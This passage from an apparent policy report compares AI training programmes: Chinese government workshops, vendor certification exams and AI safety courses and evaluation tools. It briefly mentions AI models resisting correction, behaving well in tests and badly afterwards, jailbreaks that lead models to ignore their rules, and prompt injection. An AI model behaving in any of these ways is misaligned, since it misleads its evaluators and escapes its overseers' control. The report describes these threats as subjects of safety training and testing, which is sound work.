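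Lecture titles are weak evidence of what the lecturers said. The professor who spoke about healthcare in developing countries, for example, may have spent half an hour on why diagnostic software fails in new hospitals. Still, this timetable would suggest to trainees that their main task is finding uses for AI.

Five of the 17 lecturers worked for companies, including the phone maker OPPO and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. At least two of the five worked in international business. Company employees know how their products behave in use, but a sales manager has little reason to dwell on the products' failures.

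The Commerce Ministry's Nanjing course had nine topics. Two covered Chinese culture and China's success in reducing poverty, and one introduced AI. The other six covered uses of AI and big data in weather science, the Internet of Things, healthcare, marine science, disaster management and the metaverse. None was about safety, testing or regulation. The healthcare lectures ranged from predicting and diagnosing disease to personalised treatment, and the organisers promised to show how AI can improve efficiency and quality. An official who later had to assess a proposal for X-ray software would have a good idea of what the software was for, but the syllabus offered no obvious help in finding out whether it worked on patients in her own country.

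The earlier course in Beijing did include AI policy and governance, though listed alongside China's path to modernisation and several of its foreign-policy initiatives.

The Shenzhen course offered the best opportunity to teach evaluation. Its trainees visited eight companies, including the medical equipment maker Mindray, and worked in groups on AI projects for industries in their own countries, which they presented at the end. A lecturer could have asked each group which local data it would test its system on and what result would make it cancel the project. Harbin Institute of Technology mentions no such requirement in its account of the projects, but adding one would take perhaps an afternoon.

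Training in weather forecasting may spread testing habits better than any of the general AI courses. Xi promised to help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese AI-based early-warning system for dangerous weather. The university that taught the Nanjing course has also trained almost 6,000 meteorologists and hydrologists from 158 countries, and it follows the World Meteorological Organization's standards for their education. Forecasters find out within days whether a prediction was right. Suppose MAZU issues 40 flood warnings in a season, 30 floods follow them, and another ten floods arrive without warning. One warning in four was false, and the system missed one flood in four. A forecaster can work this out without knowing how the model works. At the hospital, by contrast, a missed case of tuberculosis may not come to light for months.

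### Risk in the speeches and in China's own rules

The Chinese officials who open the workshops warn mainly about the risk of being left out. In May 2025 Vice-Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu warned against "digital hegemony" and said AI should not belong only to rich countries or individuals. At the fourth workshop Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin said that AI could make the rich richer, and that conflict might follow if a few countries and companies monopolised it.

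This is itself a view of risk, and an official could take it home as easily as a technical lesson. The American programme encourages buyers to ask whether an adversary controls the supplier. A Chinese workshop would encourage them to ask whether the hospital can run the software on its own computers, adapt it to the local language and still afford it in five years. Many poor hospitals should ask these sensible questions more often, but none of them is about how often the software is wrong.

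China's domestic policy covers much more than these speeches. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in September 2024, addresses harmful uses as well as flaws in the technology, such as bias and unreliable output. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) summarises an international plan that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology helped to produce in July 2026. The plan calls for controls that vary with risk and for attention to ethics throughout a system's life. It also promotes sharing tools that explain models and reduce bias, and promises to make governance training more widely available, with a focus on developing countries.

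China has practical tools to teach as well as principles. *Can China's Artificial Intelligence governance experience travel?*, an article from Pakistan's state news agency, APP, describes several. Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry a visible notice and machine-readable data in the file. In the car industry, engineers test vehicles in the factory and record later software updates and repairs so that investigators can establish responsibility after an accident.

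Both practices would be useful at the hospital. A label would remind a doctor that AI had written a patient's notes, though she still wouldn't know whether they were right about penicillin. Recording updates, as the car engineers do, might do more good. If the hospital logged which version of the X-ray software read each image, and reran its 500 test images after every update, it could catch a version that performed worse than the last. An official could learn this in an hour, but nothing in the lecture lists from Nanjing and Shanghai shows that anyone taught it. If any lecture covered it, it was most likely the Shanghai one on standards.

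Officials may also pick up Chinese rules outside training courses. Zhu Xufeng, dean of a public policy school at Tsinghua, told a forum in Shanghai that governments can study what China has done and borrow selectively, or write new rules jointly with it and others. Selective borrowing is close to what Acharya calls localisation. A labelling law in Laos, for example, could come from a civil servant who had only read the Chinese rule online.

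### The Commerce Ministry files

The most detailed evidence on the content of Chinese training covers courses on all subjects, not just AI. An Atlantic Council report draws on 1,691 Commerce Ministry files describing 795 courses in 2021 and 2022, with 21,123 participants. The courses were presumably online because of the pandemic. Each description gives the objectives, a content outline, the instructors' names, the countries invited and the type of trainee sought. Most courses lasted two or three weeks, and 68% were for groups of 25.

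The author read the descriptions and sorted the courses into six categories.

| Category | Share of courses | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly authoritarian | 25% | Practices that liberal democracies widely see as infringing personal freedom, such as state control of the media |
| Potentially authoritarian | 10% | Practices that have sometimes infringed freedom, including technology that could serve surveillance |
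| Infrastructure and resource access | 22% | Renewable energy, farm machinery, mining |
| Information operation access | 2% | Chinese language and culture |
| Security access | 5% | Satellite imagery, aviation emergencies |
| Others | 35% | Pest control, climate change, preschool education |

The shares are approximate and add up to 99%. The author chose the categories, and some of the labels reflect a judgement about China's motives. For example, a course on solar power is listed under "infrastructure and resource access" because it might help China obtain resources, but an energy official from Ghana might have listed it under "electricity". Another researcher could therefore produce a noticeably different table from the same files.

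The study's other main claim, that even technical courses include lessons on China's political and economic success, is easier to check. A satellite navigation seminar with ten topics and a port management seminar with fifteen each included at least two or three topics unrelated to the subject. The Nanjing AI course, held two years after the period the files cover, has the same pattern, with two of its nine topics on China and its achievements.

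Whether such lessons promote authoritarian rule depends on what the lecturers say. The author did not have the lecture materials and inferred their content from the instructors' other work. Ding Yifan, one of the six people who taught port management, had argued in an online lecture that multi-party politics would break China apart. Ding may have repeated this to the port officials, or may have discussed only trade. Officials from poor countries could also reasonably want to hear about China's reduction of poverty, whatever they think of its politics.

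Most of the courses required trainees to submit a report before they started, describing recent developments in their country, its cooperation with other countries on the subject, and ideas for working with China. The author regards the reports as useful intelligence because they show Chinese officials where a country stands and who might be willing to help them.

A more ordinary purpose is also possible. The Wuhan Research Institute of Posts and Telecommunications' *Seminar on ICT-Driven Digital Economy Transformation for Developing Countries* asked trainees to prepare slides about their own countries and compare experiences in class. Good teachers often do this, and it could help a lecturer adapt a foreign practice to local conditions. The same slides could serve both purposes. A health ministry that sends someone on an AI course might sensibly read her report first and remove any details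 about weaknesses in hospital systems.

### Political control and the case for inclusion

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants its own approach to spread. He accepts that Chinese training offers partner countries important opportunities for development, but he expects China to keep some control over the technology. He gives the example of a Chinese language model that censors material about the right to protest wherever people use it. That norm would spread through the product even if China trained no foreign officials or engineers.

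The Chinese government describes the same activity as help for countries that the leading AI powers have neglected. In October 2026, the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun said that every country has "the right to possess the foundational capabilities for independent AI ..." and to find a path that suits its own conditions (Xinhua, *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation*, 2026). He also called for respect for every country's digital sovereignty.

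Both accounts could be true. A government that controls its own AI can resist a foreign vendor that raises prices or cuts off service. It can also use AI to watch journalists, and a principle that lets each government choose its own path doesn't protect them. So the political effect of the training may depend more on the trainees' government than on the lecturers.

Participants speak mostly about access and independence. At the May 2025 workshop, Chola Milambo, Zambia's ambassador to the United Nations, praised China's help with weather warnings and farming, and the Kenyan official John Nusu Nwamanzi hoped to take home insights into AI research and its uses. At the fourth workshop, Renan Gaya, who directs AI work at a Brazilian ministry, warned of "new forms of technological dependence". In China Daily's *Harnessing AI to narrow world tech gap* (2026), he credits China with helping other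 countries build their own capacity by sharing open-source models and knowledge.

Political leaders have expressed similar views. At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for AI that is secure and respects national sovereignty. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said that emerging economies must contribute to AI, not just consume it (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026).

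Chinese state media reported all these remarks, and most of the speakers were at a ceremony, where guests rarely criticise their host. Milambo also co-chairs a diplomatic group on AI training with China. The remarks are poor evidence of the courses' quality, but they give a fair idea of the reasons governments offer for accepting the help. No speaker praises Chinese censorship or describes a testing method they learned.

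The United Nations has given some support to the case for inclusion. Its Department of Economic and Social Affairs worked with China on a workshop in Hangzhou for senior officials from Africa and the Asia-Pacific in May 2026. The department's head, Li Junhua, told them that very few countries have rules for the responsible use of AI in public administration (United Nations, *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop*). In countries without such rules, even a brief course from a foreign government may be an official's first introduction to the subject.

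### Evidence of changed views or laws

The Atlantic Council's study did not test whether the courses had any effect. Its author left that question to later research with local experts, and expected the answer to vary with local interests and politics. The organisers' accounts report little beyond attendance. CGAIG reports that several trainees from the April course wanted joint research with Chinese institutions, which shows goodwill but not a change in how anyone tests or regulates AI.

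Laws that resemble China's do not by themselves show that Chinese training influenced them. The Atlantic Council mentions countries that have adopted parts of China's top-down approach to the internet, and cites press reports on Thailand and Vietnam. Basu, though critical of China, thinks the spread of online content controls mainly reflects domestic politics. Governments that want to block websites can get the idea without sending officials on a course, and can buy the equipment from several suppliers.

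Basu also doubts that developing countries will align completely with China's vision. In May 2026 he wrote that they had not backed the new institutions China was proposing. That point is out of date now that WAICO has 38 founding members, but joining an organisation commits a government to much less than copying Chinese rules would. Brazil is a founding member, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, and its official came to Beijing to talk about reducing dependence.

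Selection effects are also likely. According to the Atlantic Council, a Chinese embassy learns of a course about three months ahead, and its staff choose whom to invite. These staff may well prefer people who already like working with China.

The 5,000 places are enough to study the training's effects with a lottery. Embassies could nominate two suitable officials for each place and draw lots between them. Two years later, researchers could read the tenders and draft rules that the chosen and unchosen officials had worked on, and count how many required tests on local patients and how many gave the state new powers over what people may publish. The first count would measure the spread of safety norms, and the second the export of political control.

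## What AI certification exams teach about risk and testing

Engineers who never attend a government course may still learn about AI from a foreign company by studying for its certification exams. The company publishes an outline of each exam, which lists the topics and usually the share of the marks that each carries. These outlines are a good public record of what the company wants the people it certifies to know about risk and testing.

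The exams are easy to access from other countries. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers its AI Practitioner exam online and in several languages, including Arabic, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. The University of Nairobi's website hosts Huawei's *HCIA-AI V3.0 Exam Outline* (2020), which covers the Chinese company's entry-level AI certificate.

### From outline to lesson

Teachers who prepare people for an exam have good reason to follow its outline closely. Fast Lane's *Exam Prep*, a commercial course for the AI Practitioner exam, copies AWS's headings and their numbering. ExamPal's *AWS Certified AI Practitioner Study Guide* comes with 440 practice questions arranged by the same outline. AWS's own preparation plan starts with reading the exam guide and later covers each topic and the related AWS services.

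Huawei Cloud's *HCCDA-AI*, a beginners' certificate, has 409 minutes of online lessons, including a 16-minute lesson on testing AI products. The lesson on the exam outline and sample questions lasts 60 minutes, and the longest, on making posters with an image generator, lasts 72.

Students can also use the weights to decide where to spend their time. If a candidate for the AI Practitioner exam raises her score in the largest section, which carries 28% of the marks, from 60% to 80%, her total rises by 5.6 percentage points. The same improvement in the section on responsible AI, which carries 14%, adds 2.8. KodeKloud's *The Complete AWS Certified AI Practitioner (AIF‑C01) Study Guide* puts the 28% figure near the top of its advice and notes that candidates often have to match an AWS service to a use. According to the guide, three weeks of focused study is enough for most people.

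The format of the questions matters too. Educative's *AIF-C01 Domain 4*, an unofficial set of practice questions, describes a healthcare provider that ensures its diagnostic model is equally accurate for all ethnic groups. The student has to choose whether this is an example of explainability, fairness, sustainability or security. Picking "fairness" shows that she knows a useful term, but not that she could design the test or decide how large a gap should stop a hospital from using the model. A practical exam could test those skills. Huawei Cloud's beginners' certificate includes a lab exam, but its four practice exercises cover programming, reading text from images and recognising goods in shops.

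Some students have a further incentive to collect certificates. *HICT Competition 2025–26 Exam Outline Cloud Track* (Huawei, 2025), a contest outline hosted by an Iraqi university, offers 50 bonus points to students who have recently passed one of Huawei's basic certificates in cloud computing, big data or AI. The first round has 60 questions worth 1,000 points in total, so the bonus equals about three questions.

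### The weights compared

The outlines below come from five companies and cover several kinds of job. AWS sets one exam for people who use AI and a harder one for developers. Microsoft's *Study guide for Exam AI-103* is for engineers who build AI applications and agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Microsoft also has a beginners' exam, AI-901, to replace one that it planned to retire on 30 June 2026, according to Nemnom, who writes study guides. Google Cloud's *Generative AI Leader Certification exam guide* is for people who promote AI within a business and don't have to build it. Alibaba Cloud's *Exam outline update* (2026) gives the new weights for an exam on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Huawei Cloud lists the weights for HCIA-AI, the certificate in the Nairobi document.

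| Exam | Intended for | Share for safety, security or responsible AI | Share for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AI Practitioner | AI users | 14% responsible AI, plus 14% security, compliance and governance | No separate share; one of four tasks in a 28% section |
| AWS Generative AI Developer | Experienced developers | 20% | 11%, including troubleshooting |
| Microsoft AI-901 | Beginners in AI development | No separate share; part of a 40–45% section | No separate share |
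| Microsoft AI-103 | AI engineers | No separate share; mostly in a 25–30% section | No separate share; mostly in a 30–35% section |
| Google Cloud Generative AI Leader | Business staff | No separate share; mostly in a 15% section | No separate share; part of a 20% section |
| Alibaba Cloud Large Language Model Engineer | AI engineers | 12% security and compliance | No section |
| Huawei Cloud HCIA-AI | Entry-level engineers | No section | No section |

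Microsoft and Google do not give responsible AI its own weight, but assuming that the parts of each exam section carry equal marks gives a rough estimate. In Microsoft's beginners' exam, responsible AI is one of three groups of topics in a section worth 40–45%, so it would get about 14%, the same as at AWS. In Google's exam, secure AI and responsible AI are two of three parts of a section worth about 15%, so they would get about 10% together. Neither company says that the parts carry equal marks, so the true figures could be well above or below these.

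AWS updated the outline for its AI Practitioner exam on 30 April 2026, adding topics such as AI agents, audit logs and the pricing of text, according to Chen's *AWS AI Practitioner Bedrock, RAG and Responsible AI Guide 2026* (2026). CloudCertPrep's *Guidelines for Responsible AI Practice Questions*, which its publisher last checked in June, still lists the responsible AI section at 14% of the exam.

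In June 2026, Alibaba Cloud raised the share of exam marks for agents from 10% to 16%. It left security and compliance at 12%, even though an agent that can send messages or change records gives an engineer more to worry about than a chatbot that only answers questions. The company may teach some precautions in the agents section.

Huawei's 2020 exam outline has nine sections. The opening overview carries 10% of the marks and covers five topics, one of which is "AI Disputes". If the five topics counted equally, AI disputes would get 2% of the marks. Huawei does not explain what the disputes are. In December 2025, Huawei Cloud's page for the certificate still had the same nine sections, with minor changes to the weights. For example, the practical experiment had risen from 15% to 17%, and the company's business AI platform had fallen from 8% to 5%.

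That page has no version number, and Huawei may have newer outlines. Open Exam Prep, an unofficial practice site, describes a version 3.5 in which the overview is worth 8%. Sellers of practice questions advertise a version 4.0. Either version could include more about safety than the official page does.

### How to pass without responsible AI

The AI Practitioner exam has 50 questions that count and 15 that AWS is trying out for later exams. At 14% of the marks, responsible AI accounts for about seven of the 50. AWS requires candidates to pass the exam as a whole but not each section. Consider a candidate who misses all seven of these questions and answers the rest correctly:

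50 − 7 = 43 correct answers

43 ÷ 50 = 86%

She would almost certainly pass, but nobody outside AWS can prove it because AWS does not publish the number of correct answers a candidate needs. AWS converts the number of correct answers into a score between 100 and 1,000, adjusting for small differences in difficulty between versions of the exam. The pass mark is 700, which does not mean 70% of answers must be correct. If the scale ran in a straight line from no correct answers to 50, 700 would be two thirds of the way up, or about 34 correct answers. AWS does not describe the scale this way, so 34 is only a guide.

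If she also missed the seven questions on security, compliance and governance, she would have 36 correct answers, or 72%, which might or might not be enough to pass. The harder exam for developers has 65 questions, including 13 on safety, security and governance. A candidate who missed all 13 could still get 80% of the questions correct.

Few real candidates would know so little about one section and so much about the others. Guessing also helps, since AWS does not deduct marks for wrong answers. Someone guessing at random on seven four-option questions would get one or two right on average and miss all seven only about 13% of the time.

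AWS has a reasonable case for not requiring a pass in each section, because seven questions are too few to measure what someone knows. If candidates had to get at least five of the seven right, a fairly well-prepared person with a 75% chance on each question would still fail the section about one time in four. AWS advises candidates to interpret section results with caution. A longer section on responsible AI would make the results more reliable, but it would require a longer exam or fewer questions on something else.

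The certificate therefore gives the hospital director who is about to buy X-ray software weak evidence that an engineer knows how to look for unfair results. The director could ask to see the engineer's score report, which may include a table of her strengths and weaknesses by section, but would learn more by asking her how she would test the software.

### Which harms the outlines name

AWS expects certification candidates to know many of the common ways AI goes wrong. A model can state falsehoods fluently ("hallucination"), give different answers to the same question, and work less well for some groups of people than for others. Candidates should also know about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read.

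AWS describes several of these harms from the point of view of the company that uses the AI. It lists biased output and hallucinations as legal risks, along with copyright infringement claims, "loss of customer trust" and "end user risk". The end user of the hospital's X-ray software is a radiologist, and a patient whose tuberculosis the software misses may never use it. Elsewhere in the outline, AWS mentions effects on demographic groups, so a good teacher could easily discuss harm to patients too.

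Candidates for Microsoft's beginner exam learn six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. According to the exam outline, they should be able to "describe considerations" for each, which leaves teachers free to decide how deeply to cover the topic. The exam for engineers is more specific. Candidates should be able, for example, to detect made-up answers and to block instructions hidden in the text of an image, such as a scanned referral letter.

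Google Cloud certification covers privacy, bias, attacks, misuse and the usual limitations of language models. *Domain 3*, a Vietnamese study guide for the AWS developer exam, names hallucination, prompt injection and leaks of personal data as the new difficulties generative AI brings. It counts 15 skills in the section on safety, security and governance, five of which concern controls on a model's inputs and outputs.

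In these lists, safety often means keeping a product secure and its output acceptable. That is a sensible starting point for someone who installs cloud software, and it resembles the American export programme's emphasis on cybersecurity.

### Which tests they teach

AWS expects candidates to recognise three scores that compare a language model's text with a reference text written by a person. ROUGE, in its simplest form, is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the model's text. BLEU measures the share of the model's words and short phrases that appear in the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short. BERTScore uses another language model to compare the meanings of the words, so it can give credit for synonyms.

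These scores take little computation, but they can miss important errors. For example, a nurse might write "The patient cannot take penicillin", and two AI tools might each produce their own version.

| Text | Words of the nurse's note that appear in it | Simple ROUGE score | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient can take penicillin | 4 of 5 | 80% | No |
| Penicillin is unsafe for her | 1 of 5 | 20% | Yes |

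The dangerous note scores four times as high as the safe one. BERTScore would probably give the second note a fairer score, but it can also rate two sentences as very similar when only one of them contains "not". AWS also includes human evaluation among the methods, and a nurse reading the two notes would see the problem immediately.

For other kinds of model, AWS lists accuracy along with measures that can reveal when accuracy is misleading. Suppose 25 of the hospital's 500 test X-rays show tuberculosis. Software that called every patient healthy would be right 475 times, an accuracy of 95%, but would find none of the cases. The F1 score, also in the outline, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, and would be zero. An engineer who remembered this from her course would know not to rely on the accuracy figure in the vendor's brochure alone.

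The most useful item for the hospital is "subgroup analysis", the breakdown of results by sex, HIV status and so on. The AWS exam outline lists it as a way to detect bias but puts "mathematical or statistical analysis" of models outside the exam. A candidate therefore has to know that subgroup analysis exists but doesn't have to be able to do it, even though the arithmetic is easy to learn and requires only a spreadsheet.

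AWS also teaches candidates to judge a model by business results. It suggests objectives such as productivity and user engagement, and measures such as revenue per user and return on investment. Any buyer could fairly ask about these, but they can conflict with safety. A tool that saves each doctor an hour a day may do so partly because the doctors have stopped checking its notes.

Microsoft expects more of its engineering candidates. They should be able to run safety evaluations, check for declining performance after launch, keep records that let someone trace what a system did, and analyse its errors. Google Cloud also covers continuous monitoring, but its business candidates only have to recognise the practices Google recommends. Huawei's 2020 outline includes a practical experiment but gives no detail about how students should evaluate the model they build.

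None of these outlines requires a candidate to test a finished product on the buyer's own patients or customers before anyone relies on it. Some of the listed skills, especially Microsoft's, would help with such a test, but an engineer would still have to think of running one herself or learn the idea from a teacher.

### The vendor's products as the remedy

Many of the remedies are products the vendor sells. For bias, AWS lists SageMaker Clarify and SageMaker Model Monitor alongside general methods such as human audits. It lists SageMaker Model Cards for tracking a model's origins and purpose. The outline's line on compliance lists six services, all from AWS.

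AWS also names Bedrock Guardrails, which filters what users type and what models produce. AWS's *Responsible AI* page advertises that it blocks "up to 88% of harmful content". Even at that rate, 120 of every 1,000 harmful items would get through, so an engineer should not rely on the filter alone. It also would not catch a missed case of tuberculosis, because that is a misread X-ray rather than harmful text.

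Students learn faster when they can try a real product. AWS also lets customers use the filter with models they run elsewhere, which makes it less tied to one supplier. But if the hospital changes supplier, an engineer who knows only SageMaker Clarify has to start again, while one who understands subgroup analysis can carry on.

Besides naming tools, the exam outlines include the suppliers' claims about safety. AWS expects candidates to understand the benefits of its infrastructure, with "safety" and "responsibility" among the examples. Google Cloud gives about 35% of the marks to its own AI products, and that section includes describing how its platform is "responsible, secure, private, reliable, scalable". In both exams, candidates earn marks for agreeing that the supplier is safe, a claim that a hospital would want its engineer to check.

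Huawei's exam is less promotional than its reputation as a national champion might suggest. According to Huawei Cloud's page, the four sections on the company's own software, chips and platforms make up 15% of the exam, and the two on general machine learning make up 40%. The overview in the 2020 version also covers Huawei's AI strategy. By section weight, which is a crude measure, Google's exam focuses more on its own company's products than Huawei's does, though it is meant for business staff, who may have good reason to learn which products are available.

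### Deciding not to deploy

AWS teaches candidates that AI is sometimes the wrong choice. They should be able to "determine when AI/ML solutions are not appropriate", and AWS gives two examples: a project whose costs exceed its benefits, and a task that needs a specific outcome instead of a prediction, such as calculating a dose by a fixed formula.

Both are reasons not to start, which is different from deciding to stop after a test goes badly. AWS's outline doesn't include setting a limit in advance, such as the highest share of tuberculosis cases the hospital will allow the software to miss. It also excludes writing governance policies from the exam. The outline's stated aims have also moved slightly towards adoption. In an earlier version, the aim was for candidates to know enough about the appropriate use of AI to "ask relevant questions" within their organisation. In the 2026 guide,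 it is for them to identify its appropriate use "to solve business problems".

AWS may expect someone more senior to make the decision. Its separate AI Business Strategist exam tests judgement about which AI projects to pursue, how to manage their risks and how to take them from pilot to full use. The exam description does not mention how to end a project that has already reached patients.

The full outlines for AWS's AI Practitioner exam, Microsoft's two exams, Google Cloud's exam and the 2020 version of Huawei's exam do not mention dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a power station. They also do not mention loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and resists correction. The omission is reasonable for most people who take these exams. A hospital engineer who installs an X-ray reader cannot do much about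 biological weapons, and the developers of the most powerful models are better placed to test for such dangers. The omission matters more for officials who will decide whether a powerful model may operate in their country.

Some of the newer material teaches modest forms of control. Microsoft expects engineers to govern agents with oversight modes, constraints and limits on tool use, and to require a person's approval at certain steps. AWS (2026) added similar skills, including permission for each tool and human approval, to its exam for ordinary software developers as part of its autumn 2026 changes. The new version began on 1 December.

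At the hospital, an engineer could use these skills on an agent that arranges appointments. She might let it read the calendar and propose a time, but require a receptionist to confirm before it cancels anything, and give it no access to medical records. The same habits would be useful with a far more capable system, though they depend on the system staying within its limits. AWS's new exam does not cover how to design governance frameworks, so a developer may learn how to add an approval step without learning who in the organisation should decide where one belongs.

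AWS's rules for customers also go beyond its introductory exam. In its Responsible AI Policy, AWS (2025) forbids customers from using its AI for deliberate disinformation, unlawful tracking or impersonation without consent. The full AI Practitioner exam outline does not mention this policy. An engineer whose employer wanted to track journalists could therefore hold the certificate without knowing that AWS bans unlawful tracking.

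### Countries, languages and classrooms

The weights are poor evidence of a difference between American and Chinese safety norms, because the exams differ in age and purpose. AWS gives responsible AI and security a combined 28%, Alibaba gives them 12%, and Huawei has no separate section for them. Huawei's nine sections date from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when fewer companies had to worry about what a chatbot might tell their customers. Alibaba's exam is almost entirely about language models. Two Chinese companies also differ from each other, as do two American ones, and AWS's developer exam has a section on testing while its introductory exam does not. A fair comparison would need exams for the same job, at the same level and from the same year.

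Headings can also mislead. Alibaba's "Security and compliance" heading might cover prompt injection, personal data, Chinese rules on what AI may publish, or all of these. Its weight is 12% in each case, but an engineer abroad would learn quite different lessons depending on what it covers.

Translation delays the spread of norms through these exams. Microsoft updates the English version of an exam first and aims to update the other languages about eight weeks later, but sometimes misses that schedule. AWS withdrew the old English version of its exam for machine-learning engineers in September 2026, but kept it in Japanese, Korean and Simplified Chinese until 14 January 2027. The new version has updated material on responsible AI, so an engineer in Seoul taking the exam in Korean has to study the older material for more than three months after the English version changes. Certificates also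 remain valid after the exam outlines change. Those from AWS and Huawei last three years, while Microsoft's certificates for engineers expire after one.

The largest gap is between what the exam outline covers and what engineers learn and remember. A lecturer in Nairobi could spend a lively afternoon on "AI Disputes", using the case of a hospital that trusted its software too much, even though the topic may be worth only 2% of the marks. Another could read out the definition of fairness and move on to a section worth more. Someone who studies for three weeks might answer all seven questions on responsible AI correctly but forget most of the material by the time their hospital buys X-ray software a year later.

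## Courses and testing tools whose subject is AI safety

The certification exams from AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Huawei leave out dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Several nonprofits teach these subjects, mostly to people who hope to work on them. Governments have set up AI safety institutes (some now use "security" in their names instead), which test advanced models and share their methods with other countries.

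### Courses from nonprofits

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit in London, runs online courses on AI safety. It grew out of a reading programme in Cambridge with a syllabus by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has been a major funder. Participants apply, read each week's texts and discuss them in a small group with a facilitator. The technical course has covered why a trained system might pursue goals its developers did not intend, and how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, a problem researchers call scalable oversight.

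The ILINA Program in Nairobi offers research fellowships to Africans who want to study the largest risks from AI and how governments might manage them. AI Safety Asia focuses on civil servants.

An engineer who took BlueDot's AI safety course would return to her hospital with a different view of risk than a colleague who earned a cloud computing certificate. She would know why a model might behave well during a test and badly afterwards, but she might still not know how to check how well a model reads X-rays of patients with HIV.

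These courses give trainees more chance to argue about a norm than a multiple-choice exam does, and people who meet every week may stay in touch. But applicants usually care about AI safety already, so some graduates who find jobs in the field might have found them without the course.

### How a testing tool can teach a norm

Many more engineers will use a safety institute's software than will take a course. The UK AI Security Institute publishes a free framework called Inspect for testing language models. Suppose the hospital's engineer wants to check the tool that turns consultations into clinical notes. She would work through four steps:

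1. **Task.** She collects 200 transcripts and writes down what each note must contain, such as "allergic to penicillin". In Inspect, a task joins these examples to a way of prompting the model and a way of marking its answers.
2. **Model.** She names the model, and Inspect sends it each transcript. She can test a rival product on the same transcripts by changing one setting.
3. **Scorer.** The scorer marks each note. A simple one looks for a particular phrase, while a more flexible one asks a second language model to judge whether the note is right.
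4. **Result.** Inspect calculates the share of correct notes and a standard error, which indicates how far that share might be off by chance. It also saves a log of every transcript, answer and mark.

Suppose the results look like this, with invented numbers:

| Language of consultation | Notes | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 150 | 148 | 98.7% |
| Kiswahili | 50 | 42 | 84% |
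| All | 200 | 190 | 95% |

The overall result is 95%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. An engineer who reported only that figure would have used Inspect correctly but missed the serious problem that one in six Kiswahili notes is wrong. Inspect lets her choose the patients, split the results by language and decide what error rate should stop the hospital from using the tool, but it doesn't require her to do any of these.

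Still, anyone who uses the software will get into the good habits of writing down the right answers before the test, running the same test on competing products and keeping a record that a colleague can check.

The ready-made tests reflect a more specific view of risk. A companion library, Inspect Evals, includes WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. AgentHarm tests whether an AI agent will carry out harmful requests, and Cybench tests agents on hacking challenges. An engineer who browsed this library would learn that professional testers worry about dangerous capabilities. For medicine, she would find tests such as PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, but she would have to build a test for her own hospital's notes.

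Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the two institutes should share evaluation tools like Inspect by default. Other institutes could then contribute sooner, and common standards would spare companies from conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to countries with weak rules. But Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same methods, and of strategies that become hard to correct once several institutes have adopted them. For example, if a popular scorer mishandled Kiswahili, ten institutes using it could all get the same wrong result.

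### The same tests in ten languages

An international network of safety institutes has tried out shared methods in three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test of chatbots in February 2025 and a test of agents in July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the chatbot exercise. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent exercise, which also had a separate cybersecurity strand led by the UK. Singapore's institute led the tests in the table and used its own free toolkit, Moonshot, instead of Inspect.

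| | Chatbots, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Subjects | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, jailbreaking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information |
| Size of test | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Average safe result for the two models | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between automated and human markers | Up to 18.9% | 15–36% for one automated judge, 23–41% for the other |

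The chatbots were usually a little less safe in other languages than in English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English result. The gap was widest for jailbreaking, where a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these attempts safely. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in several other languages. In Kiswahili, Malay and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

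In tests of agents, the institutes found no consistent pattern across languages. English had a slightly higher pass rate overall, but only because of one of the two models. The low pass rates don't separate unsafe behavior from clumsiness, because an agent failed if it did something harmful, refused an innocent request or, in some tasks, couldn't work the tools. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks ended in technical failure. People who use the marking scheme also learn that excessive caution is a fault, which is a norm about acceptable deployment.

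The exercises gave staff from several countries practice in deciding what counts as safe. One prompt was a question about whether a DNA test would work on a lock of hair belonging to a named man at a given address. The model's answer described what the test would need and included advice to consult a professional. The automated judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human marker rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage testing the man's hair.

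Some disagreements came from local law and custom. Canada's team found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. In the agent exercise, markers had trouble agreeing whether it was unsafe to send a patient's data to a doctor with the name attached. A radiologist who needs a second opinion would expect the name to be included, while a privacy officer might object.

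The participants changed the method as they went. They added a "not applicable" label for answers that were neither safe nor unsafe. After the chatbot exercise, they asked Singapore to hide the automated verdicts from the human markers, which it did in the next round. France rewrote the automated judge's instructions and tried them on another model. This is a modest form of what Acharya calls localisation, although Singapore still ran the main tests and led the analysis.

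### Who designs the tests and who runs them

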